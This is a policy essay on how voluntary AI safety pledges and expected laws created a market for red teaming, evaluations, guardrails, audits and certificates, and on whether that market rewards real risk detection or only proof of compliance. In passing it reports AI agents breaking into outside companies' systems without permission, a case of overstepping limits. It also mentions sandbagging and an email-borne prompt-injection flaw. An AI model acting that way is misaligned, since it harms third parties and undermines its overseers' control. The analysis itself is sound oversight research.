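# How voluntary AI safety commitments created a market for safety services, and what that market rewards

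## What safety services are and how to tell what a market rewards

AI safety services are paid work and products meant to find, reduce or certify the risks of an AI system. Sellers include testing firms, software companies, consultancies and some non-profit research groups. Buyers include frontier developers, which train the most capable general AI models, as well as banks, hospitals and employers that build another company's model into their operations. Much of the trade has developed since 2023, helped by voluntary pledges and by laws that were expected but not yet in force.

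A company may buy a safety test to learn about danger, to show that it tested, or both. The first purpose requires a seller who will find the worst dangers, while the second requires a report that will satisfy a customer, a regulator or a court at a tolerable price. Some observers think private evaluators can and do find danger, others think the market mainly sells proof of compliance, and others think only public testers can correct what private ones get wrong.

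The trade's general term for its work, assurance, is ambiguous. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a market survey by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), defines it as measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of AI systems. A buyer may want the measurement to learn how trustworthy a system is, or the communication to show others that it is trustworthy. *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem*, by the non-profit coalition Partnership on AI, sets the goal as "justified trust", meaning trust that is both well-founded and demonstrable. But a seller can help a buyer demonstrate trust that is not well-founded.

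Much of the demand for safety services comes from soft law, such as pledges, codes, standards and guidance. The legal scholar Gary Marchant, in *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, describes soft law as instruments that set substantive expectations but that governments cannot directly enforce. For example, the AI Principles of the OECD, an organisation of 38 countries, set out high-level norms for managing AI, but a company that ignores them breaks no law. *Soft law 2.0* reports a review of 634 soft law programmes published by the end of 2019. About 79 percent were principles, recommendations or strategies, and only 16 programmes were certification or voluntary schemes. Most soft law therefore sets goals for companies without specifying how anyone would check whether they meet them. Companies may still want the kind of check that safety services provide, because compliance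 can head off stricter law, help them get insurance or protect their reputation.

### What the buyer receives

Red teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a system fail or misbehave in order to find its weaknesses. With AI models, this often means searching for inputs that cause undesirable behaviour, as Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The buyer receives a set of successful attacks, a judgement of how serious each one is and often advice on fixing the weaknesses. Frontier developers are the typical customers. One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), mentions "red teaming vendors" who work alongside in-house experts, and specialised firms for risks that need expert knowledge. Red teaming was less widely known elsewhere in 2024. In DSIT's survey of UK business leaders,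 35 percent were familiar with it, compared with 94 percent for performance testing. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed campaign proves much less, because the outcome depends on the attackers' skill, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing*, and on how many hours of work the client paid for.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. The buyer receives an account of the method and scores, such as how often the model solved a set of hacking exercises or how much better people did at a task with the model than with an internet search alone. Frontier developers buy evaluations of dangerous capabilities, while companies that deploy AI are more often interested in whether the product works. *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes a pilot in which AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary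 of a Singapore government agency, paired 17 deployers of generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. Most deployers were interested in the risks of inaccuracy, unsafe content, and breaking the rules for their particular use. Testers mostly created new test data for each application and rarely relied on standard benchmarks. The pilot can't be used to estimate how many buyers would choose such testing over a review of their documents, because AI Verify Foundation excluded process compliance from the start.

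A test score is useful evidence about a danger only if the test measures that danger. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier AI developers, gives the example of a biological weapons test built on questions about pathogens. A high score might reflect the ability to help make a weapon or just knowledge of general microbiology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the wider problem that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. Scores can also be too high because test questions leaked into the training data, or too low because the model performed below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging.

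A guardrail is software around a model that blocks or flags harmful inputs and outputs. The buyer gets a filter that runs on every request, usually with a log of what it stopped, rather than a report of findings. Companies that offer a chatbot to the public are natural customers because they often rent the underlying model and cannot retrain it. The log shows that the filter stops some requests, but it omits the harmful ones the filter failed to recognise, which matter most. Anyone who wants to know how well a guardrail works therefore has to commission a separate attack on it.

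Governance software keeps records of how a company manages its AI, such as an inventory of its systems, risk questionnaires, policies and approvals. DSIT groups these procedural tools with consulting and training, separately from the technical tools that assess AI systems themselves. The usual buyer is a compliance or risk department, often in an industry like finance or pharmaceuticals that already uses other kinds of assurance. The records can show that somebody completed a risk assessment on a certain date, but not whether the assessment was any good. In 2024 the UK had no system for checking that the assurance products on sale could identify and reduce harm. DSIT also cited a World Privacy Forum review, which found that about 38 percent of the AI governance tools it examined mentioned, recommended or incorporated problematic metrics that could result in harm.

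An audit is a systematic check of an organisation or a system against a standard, or against the organisation's own claims. The buyer receives a report with conclusions, the evidence for them and a list of shortfalls. Customers include developers that want outside support for their safety claims and employers that must obtain a bias audit of their hiring software. The DRCF, a forum of UK regulators, interviewed assurance firms for *Ensuring Trustworthy AI* (2024) and found that "audit" could mean anything from light-touch advice to scrutiny of a system's whole life. Larger firms tended to offer full technical audits, while smaller ones tended to offer a more hands-off review of governance.

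That difference in content matters more than the difference in size. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes process audits, which examine a company's governance and quality management, from technology-oriented audits, which examine the properties of the AI system. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* give good examples of process auditing. In one step, the auditor checks whether company policies include regular verification of where AI data resides. In another, the auditor checks whether a review triggered an update to the assurance policies in the past 12 months. An auditor could complete both steps without running the AI. The NTIA, a US government agency, recommends that an audit also establish whether the system is fit for its actual use and whether independent evaluators judge that it has reduced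 risks enough.

A certificate is a short public statement that an organisation passed an audit. ANSI, the American standards institute, describes how independent bodies certify organisations against standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, which covers the management of AI. The buyer is typically a supplier with cautious customers, who can cite the certificate in a tender or on a website. The certificate shows that the organisation's management system met the standard at the time of the audit. It does not show that any particular model is safe, or how thorough the audit was. Its brevity also makes it valuable. In DSIT's focus groups, members of the public judged technology by shortcuts such as familiar brands, word of mouth and certification marks. The resulting misunderstanding has long been familiar to financial auditors, and Brundage and colleagues describe it by its professional name, the expectations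 gap. The public believes that an audit rules out fraud, but the auditor undertakes to do much less.

### Who does the examining

AI researchers commonly classify evaluators by their independence. *FLARE-AI* (2026) defines first-party evaluation as in-house, second-party evaluation as contracted, and third-party evaluation as independent. Other fields use the same terms differently, which causes confusion. A security firm that a developer hires to attack a new model according to the developer's instructions is a second party on the researchers' scale. ANSI, however, counts consultants who act on an organisation's behalf as part of a first-party audit, and reserves "second-party" for a customer who inspects a supplier. The Frontier Model Forum's third-party assessors include outside specialists who add capacity to a developer's own team.

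One firm doing one job can therefore carry three labels. A system card, the document that a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards, may mention third-party testing without making clear what the term means. The researchers' usage is the most helpful for judging a market because it depends on who controls the work. In this sense, a third-party evaluator is independent of both the developer and its contractors, and a contractor who works to the developer's instructions is a second party, however distinguished its staff. However, Brundage and colleagues observe that outsiders free of conflicts of interest often cannot see enough to assess the risk, while companies have the access but lack the credibility. Who pays the evaluator is a further complication under any of the labels.

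### What a market optimizes

A market rewards the quality of a service whose improvement would win the seller the most extra business. Suppose a testing firm has one spare month of an engineer's time. It can use the month to develop a harder attack that would catch failures its present tests miss, or to deliver results faster, in a report that follows a new law clause by clause. The market rewards detection if the harder attack would bring in more clients, and proof if the faster, tidier report would.

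A market can contain a lot of honest testing and still reward something else at the margin. For example, buyers may require basic competence from every seller and then choose among the competent ones by speed or price. Sellers would then gain nothing by finding more problems, even if most tests found some.

Buyers' motives are also not enough to tell us what a market rewards. A buyer who sincerely wants to know the danger but cannot tell a deep test from a shallow one will choose by what is visible, so sellers will improve that. A cynical buyer who only wants a document to show a regulator or customer will pay for real detection if that reader can tell the difference.

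The evidence on clients' motives is ambiguous. Many sellers told the DRCF that reputation was their clients' main reason for buying, with laws such as the EU's AI Act gaining in importance. But clients who care about their reputation may want to find dangers that could lead to a disaster, as well as a certification to show others. The services they don't buy may be better evidence of their motives. Pratt reports in *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?* that clients request monitoring after deployment less than any other service, although that is when most users encounter the system. Clients intent on learning about dangers would presumably want this monitoring. However, Pratt attributes the weak demand for independent assurance to unclear regulation, worries about exposing proprietary systems, and limited knowledge of the risks and of what assurers offer. This lack of knowledge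 could explain the low demand for monitoring about as well as indifference to danger would.

### When compliance and risk measurement part

Complying means meeting a stated requirement, while measuring risk means estimating how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. A compliance check also measures risk when the requirement names the danger itself and the examiner can observe it. For example, if a rule required a chatbot to withstand new attacks that an examiner invented for each test, a company could hardly pass unless its chatbot resisted such attacks, so the compliance report would also serve as a risk measurement.

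A company can meet a safety requirement without reducing the danger if the requirement names a proxy, such as a written policy or an annual review. Proxies are used because they are easy to check, and because sometimes nobody knows how to measure the danger itself. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that once a metric becomes a target, people optimize the metric and lose sight of what it was supposed to track. A company can also keep a certificate after the findings behind it are out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion that was accurate on the day of an audit may mislead within days or weeks, as the developer changes the model or the software around it.

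Paperwork still has some value, because a company with clear responsibilities and a habit of following up incidents probably does build safer systems. The case for process audits depends mostly on that probable link. Kim and colleagues, whose own method examines both process and outcomes, openly rely on the widely accepted premise that good process shapes later behaviour, and add that rigorous proof would take long studies across many fields. In the DRCF interviews, some sellers also warned that standards without enforceable regulation can reduce assurance to "checkbox exercises", and that legislation without standards gives an enforcer no baseline.

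### Three tests

Three questions help to establish which quality a given market rewards:

1. Would the result change if the danger changed but the paperwork did not?
2. Does a seller who reports bad news lose customers?
3. Do good results predict fewer later harms?

One way to test whether an AI auditor's conclusion depends on how dangerous the model is would be to substitute a more dangerous model, leave every document unchanged, and see whether the conclusion changes. Suppose, by analogy, that a restaurant's refrigerator fails and the staff, who haven't noticed, keep writing "four degrees" in the temperature log. An inspector who only reads the log will give the restaurant the same hygiene grade as last year, but one who checks the food with a thermometer will give it a lower grade.

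Now suppose that the restaurants choose and pay their own inspectors. If clients leave the inspector with the thermometer for a colleague with a clipboard, the restaurants are buying grades, and after some years few inspectors in the town will use thermometers. But clients also leave inspectors who are slow, expensive or wrong, so departures alone don't show that restaurants are buying grades. It is more useful to compare equally competent inspectors who differ in how much bad news they deliver, and see whether those who deliver more of it lose more clients.

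The town can also count cases of food poisoning. If restaurants with an A make as many diners ill over the following year as restaurants with a C, the grade measures something other than the risk of food poisoning. An inspector can take accurate temperatures and still miss salmonella in the mayonnaise. But the comparison can mislead, because a crowded restaurant will poison more people than an empty one with the same kitchen. A correct C can also look like a mistake a year later if it frightened the owner into cleaning up.

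Counting later harms comes closest to measuring what people outside the trade care about, but for AI it is the hardest of the three to do. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, systematic data on how common and severe AI harms are remain limited for most risks. For the gravest dangers that frontier developers test for, such as help with a biological weapon, nobody would want to wait for harms to count, so the evidence has to come from the other two questions and from older markets where harms have had time to accumulate.

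## How pledges and expected laws turned into purchases

In July 2023 seven AI companies promised the White House that they would test their models for dangers before release, partly with outside help. They did not say how long the tests would last, who would run them or what result would stop a release. A company that wanted to show it had kept the promise needed evidence, which it could produce itself or buy.

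Several groups help turn a promise like this into a purchase. Standards bodies and consultants turn the promise into tasks, such as documenting a system's risks. Large customers copy these tasks into questionnaires and contracts, which bind suppliers that never made the promise. Vendors then sell ready-made products, such as certificates, that suppliers can use to answer many customers' questions at once. Investors fund the vendors, partly because they hope a law will require far more companies to buy these products.

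A purchase can fall far short of the promise that led to it. A promise to look for dangerous behaviour may become a checklist item about having a red-teaming procedure, then a contract clause requiring a copy of the procedure, and then a software product that drafts one. A customer who understands testing can also demand more than the original promise required.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

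In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight White House commitments. They promised to red-team their models for misuse, societal risks and national security dangers, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and encourage outsiders to report weaknesses. They also promised to help users recognise AI-generated audio and images, publish their models' abilities and limits, study societal risks, and apply AI to major social problems. Eight more companies joined that September. Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024).

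The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, so they were preparing for a law from the start. Some requirements came quickly, in an executive order that President Biden issued in October 2023. The order, which the White House described as building on the commitments, required developers of the largest models to report their red-teaming results to the government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

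It is less clear whether the pledge led the most advanced developers to buy tests they would not have bought anyway. OpenAI had already engaged more than 50 outside experts to test GPT-4, and it published the model's system card in March 2023, four months before the pledge. Its promise of external red teaming mostly described what it already did. The promise may have changed more at companies that had never hired outside testers, and it made stopping more awkward for any signatory.

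*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025) scored all 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, while the average was just over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

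A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences against theft. The scores therefore measure disclosure better than they measure safety. A company could raise its score by publicly describing what it already did, but not by spending heavily on security that it kept secret. Outsiders face the same problem when they judge any vague pledge, so companies have a reason to buy evidence that they can show.

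The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, were more specific. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below the thresholds.

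Thresholds create work for evaluators because a company has to test a model to know whether it has crossed one. The Seoul text lists independent third-party evaluators as a possible source of evidence, but only "as appropriate", and each company chooses its own thresholds. Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to 20. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a non-profit evaluator, counted 12 companies with published frameworks, so by that count at least eight signatories had not published one.

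### From tasks to contracts

The most widely used American list of tasks, the voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework*, is older than either pledge. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published it in January 2023. The framework sorts the work into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and divides these into 72 subcategories, each a short statement of an outcome. A July 2024 supplement on generative AI lists 12 risks and more than 200 suggested actions.

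One subcategory of the NIST framework calls for regular assessments that involve independent assessors "and/or" internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system. A company can therefore meet it by hiring an outside laboratory or by using its own employees. NIST wrote the framework for organisations of every size and did not design it as a pass-or-fail test, but customers that want to compare suppliers can easily turn its 72 short statements into a spreadsheet.

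ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, went further because companies can be certified against it. In January 2025 Anthropic announced that it had been certified by Schellman, a firm that also audits cybersecurity. In June 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the large accountancy firms Deloitte, EY and PwC were preparing services to check whether AI products worked as they should.

Customers can make a voluntary standard hard to avoid. Microsoft's assurance programme for suppliers has included AI requirements since 2024 and treats ISO/IEC 42001 certification as evidence of meeting them. A small software firm that wants Microsoft's business may therefore need a certificate that no law requires. In Europe, a group of procurement specialists supported by the European Commission published model contract clauses for public bodies in March 2025. The clauses were based on the AI Act's rules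 for high-risk systems, so a public body that used them would bind its supplier to those rules by contract before they took effect as law.

Once many customers ask similar questions, a vendor can sell them all the same answer. In 2026, AICPA, the American accountants' institute, and AIUC, a start-up that certifies and insures AI agents, announced a joint product. According to *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), it combines a SOC 2 examination with a certificate based on technical tests of AI agents. SOC 2 is the report on security controls that American companies routinely request from software suppliers. The vendor repeats the tests every quarter. This package is better than one based only on paperwork, because a change in the agent's behaviour could change the result. It also fits into a purchasing process that customers already know.

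### The European code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to comply with a binding law. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them, and requires providers of the most powerful models to also assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons or loss of control. These duties began to apply in August 2025. A company can use the code to show that it meets them, or convince the Commission that it meets them in another way. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

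Most leading Western developers signed, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty, but still has to obey the Act.

The safety chapter comes closer to requiring outside testing than any earlier pledge. Signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test models with systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests. A company can skip the outside test if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already gone through the process, or if it searched early enough and could not find a qualified evaluator. The code's example of an adequate search is a public call lasting 20 business days.

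The second exception is realistic, since few organisations can test for the gravest risks, but it also lets a developer comply without an evaluator when evaluators are scarce. A new firm that counts as "qualified" under the code takes away that excuse and gains customers. The code thus rewards firms for entering the trade, although a developer that prefers not to be tested has little reason to help them enter.

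### The White House Accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "Super Intelligence" being the administration's new name for AI. The two-page document is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the executives were Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Elon Musk for xAI, Sundar Pichai for Google and Mark Zuckerberg for Meta. Amazon and Microsoft, which both signed the 2023 commitments, are not among the signatories.

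The signatories agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of oversight:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They also have to ensure that models do not hack into systems or use them in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
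3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The third layer creates the new business. The auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The company that built the controls also decided what they were intended to do. Suppose a developer intends its monitor to read one in every thousand conversations for signs of a cyberattack. An auditor could confirm that the monitor does so and correctly report that the control works, without asking whether one in a thousand is enough. A more ambitious auditor could ask that too, but the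 Accord does not require the company to hire an auditor who will.

Desai also points out that the Accord does not define who is qualified to carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. One might hire a firm that had helped to design the controls, or agree on a scope that leaves out the main risks, and customers might still take a favourable report as approval of the whole system. Desai is chief executive of Schellman, and the article proposes minimum qualifications and, where appropriate, accreditation. Those remedies would suit a firm that is already accredited, but readers can confirm the gaps in the Accord's text.

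The four layers also do not settle how much of a model the auditor may see, how often audits happen or what follows a bad result. The reports go to the company's own board, and none of the layers requires publication. Some of these terms now depend on private agreements between developers and evaluators. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) asks whether Anthropic's approach to them will create meaningful oversight.

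The government cannot enforce the Accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump also continued to oppose federal legislation. But the Accord includes a statement that it may eventually make sense to write the measures into law, and the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards. A vendor that helps shape those standards now could be well placed if Congress later adopts them. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the document as a path towards self-regulation but notes that other questions about governing frontier AI remain open.

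The Accord at first had no deadlines. On 3 December 2026 the six companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold the board committee's first meeting. There is no deadline for finishing an audit.

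Oddly, the companies have to hire their auditors a month before they have to settle the standards that the auditors would presumably check. A signed contract is enough to meet the December deadline. A developer could use the month between the deadlines to have the auditor criticise the draft standards, but an auditor who helps to write a standard is less independent when judging it.

Companies keep making new pledges. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI were among the companies that accepted the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for responsible development that followed a meeting with King Charles III.

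### How big the trade has become

The best-known estimate of the market's size covers only the UK. In its 2024 market survey, DSIT estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the country, employing more than 12,000 people in this work, and that the market was worth just over £1 billion. DSIT combined an economic assessment of the suppliers with an industry survey, expert interviews and public focus groups.

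DSIT defined assurance firms broadly. Only 84 of the 524 were specialists. The other 440 included consultancies that sell assurance alongside other advice and AI developers that sell assurance tools alongside their AI. The total covers training and governance software as well as technical tests. The figure of 12,000 people is therefore closer to a count of everyone who helps organisations show or check that their AI is trustworthy than a count of people who try to make models misbehave. DSIT did not divide the £1 billion between looking for danger and documenting compliance.

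The same survey projected that the market could reach £6.53 billion by 2035. That would require growth of 18 to 19 percent a year for 11 years, which is fast but not unusual for a young software market. The projection assumes that the UK removes barriers such as customers' poor understanding of assurance and the shortage of agreed standards. DSIT was also promoting the industry it measured. The projection is best read as what might happen if policy succeeded, and an investor could treat it as a sign that the government wanted the market to grow.

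### Who paid for the vendors

Investors have backed several kinds of safety vendor. Credo AI, which sells governance software, raised $21 million in July 2024, the month the EU published the AI Act. AIUC raised $15 million a year later to combine standards, audits and insurance for AI agents. Irregular, a security laboratory that has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic, raised $80 million in September 2025. The timing of Credo AI's round is consistent with investors betting on a legal mandate, but one round is weak evidence, and Irregular already had paying customers with an obvious reason to worry about cyberattacks.

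Larger sums went into buying whole companies. Between 2024 and early 2026, security firms bought many of the best-known start-ups in guardrails and automated red teaming, and OpenAI bought one.

| Buyer | Start-up | Announced | Main products | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | Robust Intelligence | August 2024 | Automated model tests, guardrails | Not disclosed |
| Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | April 2025 | Model scanning, red teaming, guardrails | $500–700 million (press estimates) |
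| SentinelOne | Prompt Security | August 2025 | Control of employees' AI use, guardrails | About $250 million (press estimate) |
| Cato Networks | Aim Security | September 2025 | Control of employees' AI use, guardrails | $300–350 million (press estimate) |
| F5 | CalypsoAI | September 2025 | Red teaming, guardrails | $180 million (F5's figure) |
| Check Point | Lakera | September 2025 | Guardrails, red teaming | About $300 million (press estimate) |
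| CrowdStrike | Pangea | September 2025 | Guardrails | About $260 million (press estimate) |
| OpenAI | Promptfoo | March 2026 | Automated tests and red teaming | Not disclosed |

Only the F5 price comes from the buyer, and the press estimates could be far off. Five of the eight deals came within six weeks of each other. None of the buyers was an audit firm or a maker of compliance software. Seven sell security or networking products to large companies and could add a guardrail to a customer's existing contract. OpenAI planned to build Promptfoo's tests into its platform for business agents, and advertised both security testing and records that would help customers with governance and compliance.

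### Whether the pledges caused the demand

The deals could have happened without any pledge, because companies that connect a language model to their email and files have a security problem. In June 2025 researchers at Aim Security described EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could have let an attacker extract a company's data by sending an email, without anyone clicking on it. A flaw like that would give a chief security officer enough reason to buy a guardrail, even without the Seoul commitments. Cato Networks announced that it was buying Aim Security less than three months after Aim's researchers described the flaw.

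Real attacks also help to explain the pledges. The Accord followed reports by OpenAI and Anthropic that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Mascellino reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models got into outside systems without permission. The Accord's language about unintended hacking is plainly a response to such incidents. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that September, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. If developers now spend more on testing, the incidents may have caused both the spending and the pledge. Lawsuits may also have contributed. Duball notes that OpenAI faced a class action over one of the hacks and that Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable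 legal claims".

Companies also buy tests to make sure their products are reliable, as many deployers in Singapore's testing pilot did. If a bank's chatbot invents an interest rate, the bank has a commercial problem even before regulators get involved. It may buy the same test as a bank that is worried about the AI Act, so the two motives can't be told apart from the seller's accounts.

Procurement is harder to classify as a cause. American software firms buy SOC 2 reports because customers request them, even though no general law requires it, so a market for this kind of proof can grow without a mandate. But purchasing departments take much of the content of their AI questionnaires from documents such as the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001. In these cases procurement passes the effect of soft law on to suppliers, so it is not a wholly separate cause.

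The revocation of Biden's executive order in January 2025 offers a better test, because it lowered expectations of federal rules in the United States, where most of the buyers in the table are based or do much of their business. Seven of the eight deals came after the revocation, though acquisitions should have slowed if those expectations had been the main support for guardrail companies. Some of the buyers may still have had European or state law in mind, but the pattern fits demand for security better than demand for compliance.

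The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which cover uses such as hiring and credit scoring, were due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were late. The EU then moved the date to December 2027 for most of these uses, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery. The duties of general-purpose model providers stayed in place.

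If expected law drives purchases, the delay should have hurt vendors that sell preparation for the high-risk rules more than vendors that sell protection against attacks. Testing this would require comparing both groups' European sales before and after November 2025, which isn't possible from public data because most of these vendors are private and publish few sales figures. Safety companies still found buyers and partners. OpenAI bought Promptfoo in March 2026, and AICPA and AIUC launched their joint product later that year. However, neither product depended on the EU's high-risk rules, so these deals are little evidence of how the delay affected vendors whose products did.

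Even good sales data would be hard to interpret. The EU delayed its rules but kept them, so a company might postpone an expensive audit while still paying for the software that keeps its inventory of AI systems. Sales could also hold up because annual contracts had not yet expired. If compliance vendors' sales fell and stayed down into 2027 while guardrail sales held steady, that would be strong evidence that companies had been buying compliance products because they expected the law.

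The case that pledges and expected laws led to purchases is therefore strongest for certificates, governance software and process audits, whose content comes largely from standards and whose value depends on someone asking for them. It is weakest for guardrails, which companies would want anyway. Outside evaluation of frontier models lies in between, since OpenAI paid for some before it promised any. The Accord should provide a clearer test of whether pledges lead companies to buy outside evaluation. If a signatory that had no external auditor in September 2026 hires one in the last days of December, the pledge is the most likely reason.

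## The case that private evaluators can measure risk

Under the White House Accord, each developer hires an outside auditor, but nobody has the job of checking whether the auditor is any good. The most developed case for private evaluation relies on government licensing to check auditors. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and now at Anthropic, made this case in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) and expanded it in *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023).

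Hadfield and Clark start from two weaknesses in the usual ways of governing AI. Legislatures and agencies can set goals, such as hiring software that doesn't discriminate, but they struggle to turn them into technical requirements before the technology changes. Industry bodies can write those requirements, but voters didn't choose these bodies, and how much discrimination to tolerate is a political question. Hadfield and Clark propose that governments choose the goals and private firms compete to find ways of reaching them.

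### Regulatory markets, step by step

The proposal has four steps, each meant to prevent a particular failure:

1. The government sets an outcome, either as a number (a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars) or as a principle. This stops companies and their examiners from choosing their own pass mark.
2. It licenses several private regulators that can show their methods achieve the outcome. The licence keeps out firms that sell easy approval, and having several firms prevents a monopoly.
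3. It requires companies to buy the services of a licensed regulator. They can choose and switch regulators, but they can't opt out.
4. It keeps checking the regulators' results, and restricts, suspends or revokes the licences of those that fail. This is meant to stop a regulator from winning clients by going easy on them.

A private regulator would do more than an auditor. It could write rules for its clients, monitor them continuously and, with the government's authority, fine them.

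Hadfield and Clark work through the example of biological weapons. The government would announce a date by which every developer of frontier models must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company. A group of experts would license companies whose testing gives high confidence that even state-of-the-art attacks could not make a model help terrorists produce certain toxins. The experts would decide what counts as "high confidence" and reassess the companies often, adding more specific requirements as they learned.

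In this design, the licence is supposed to guarantee that private regulators protect the public, so companies compare them only by cost and efficiency. A red-teaming firm could win business by finding the same dangers more cheaply, but it would risk its licence if it found fewer. The scheme can therefore work without developers wanting bad news, but only if the government can tell whether a cheaper test is also a weaker one.

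The licence also gives firms little commercial reason to exceed the required standard. Clark and Hadfield suggest that the government could publish its reviews of the regulators, so that the best ones attract clients who care about safety, or reward improvements with temporary exclusive access to part of the market.

### Independent verification organizations

In a voluntary variant, the government still licenses evaluators but does not require developers to buy their services. The variant's main promoter, Fathom, campaigns for states to approve independent verification organizations (IVOs). A developer could ask an IVO to certify its system and would get a legal benefit if it was certified. In a California bill that Fathom sponsored in 2025, the benefit was a defence against certain lawsuits.

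The bill, which called the private bodies "multistakeholder regulatory organizations", shows how such a licence might work. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), an applicant would give the state's attorney general a plan for testing systems, setting measurable standards and handling developers that fell short after certification. Approval would last three years, but the attorney general could withdraw it early if the body ignored its plan, if new technology made its methods obsolete, or if a system it had certified caused significant harm.

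The last ground connects the licence to actual harm, as Hadfield and Clark want. But the private body would write the detailed standards, and the attorney general could only accept or reject its plan, not change it. Because the scheme is voluntary, a developer that expects to fail could also stay out. Supporters can reply that if most careful developers held a certificate, not having one would be conspicuous, and that a voluntary scheme is easier to enact than a compulsory one.

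The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would use licensed IVOs in a compulsory scheme. Representatives from both parties introduced it in July 2026, and developers' duties would vary with their size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). OpenAI later endorsed the bill, CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

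Fathom's chief executive and Hadfield defend the bill in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026). They point out that Anthropic discovered its models' break-ins at outside companies months late, when it reviewed its records after a similar disclosure by OpenAI. The public learned of both companies' incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. An IVO would judge whether a developer's safety framework keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. This argument supports outside inspection more strongly than it supports private inspection, since a public inspector could also have searched Anthropic's records.

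### Why private firms might do it better

Supporters have four main reasons to prefer private evaluators to public ones.

The first argument is about expertise. Most people who know how to make a frontier model misbehave work for companies that build such models, and governments have trouble matching their pay. Hadfield and Clark add that even if governments could hire these people, public agencies are badly suited to the risky investment that new testing technology needs. Start-ups can raise money for this work, and if one fails, another can try. In 2020 Clark and Hadfield imagined OpenAI's safety team leaving to become such a start-up. Freedman and Hadfield think that the non-profit evaluators METR and Apollo Research, along with security and audit firms, already have much of the necessary talent.

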